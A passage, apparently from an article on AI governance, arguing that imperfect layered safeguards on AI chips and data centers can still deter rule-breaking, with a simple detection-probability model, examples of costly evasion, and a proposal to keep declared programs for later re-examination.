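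None of these figures measures how often several safeguards fail together, and most of the flaws are in ordinary software, not AI chips. Finding flaws also lets vendors repair them, which should make the layers safer in the long run. The period between disclosure and repair is probably the most dangerous for a regulator. Staff reports and an inspector's count of the chips in a room don't depend on patched software.

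### How imperfect layers can still deter

A safeguard doesn't have to catch every violation to discourage people from attempting one. Suppose an owner would gain G from a violation that goes undetected and would lose L if caught. With a detection probability of d, breaking the rule isn't worth it if

dL > (1 − d)G.

If a single layer catches 30 percent of violations, the penalty has to be at least 2.3 times the gain to deter violations. A second, independent layer that also catches 30 percent raises detection to 51 percent, so a penalty slightly smaller than the gain is enough. Neither layer would be convincing proof of compliance.

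Getting around the layers also costs money and involves more people, which reduces G and may raise d. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience with such projects, so the state might have to hire one of them, and its employees could report the work. Defeating the chips' security would similarly require people to find flaws, tamper with hardware or alter a design. Even a layer that a violator can defeat may therefore make another layer more likely to expose the violation.

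This argument works only if the violator expects to suffer the penalty. A company may treat a fine as a business expense, and a smuggler abroad may be out of reach. A government that expects a decisive advantage from a more powerful model might accept any penalty that others could realistically impose. Deterrence also weakens if regulators never act on ambiguous evidence, which is mostly what imperfect layers produce.

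Keeping records can make the threat of detection last longer. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the programs that owners declare so that verifiers can re-examine them when their methods improve. An owner might be confident of fooling today's tests but less sure of fooling those used five years from now. The records would have to be stored where the owner couldn't alter them, and the penalty would still have to matter when the deception was discovered.
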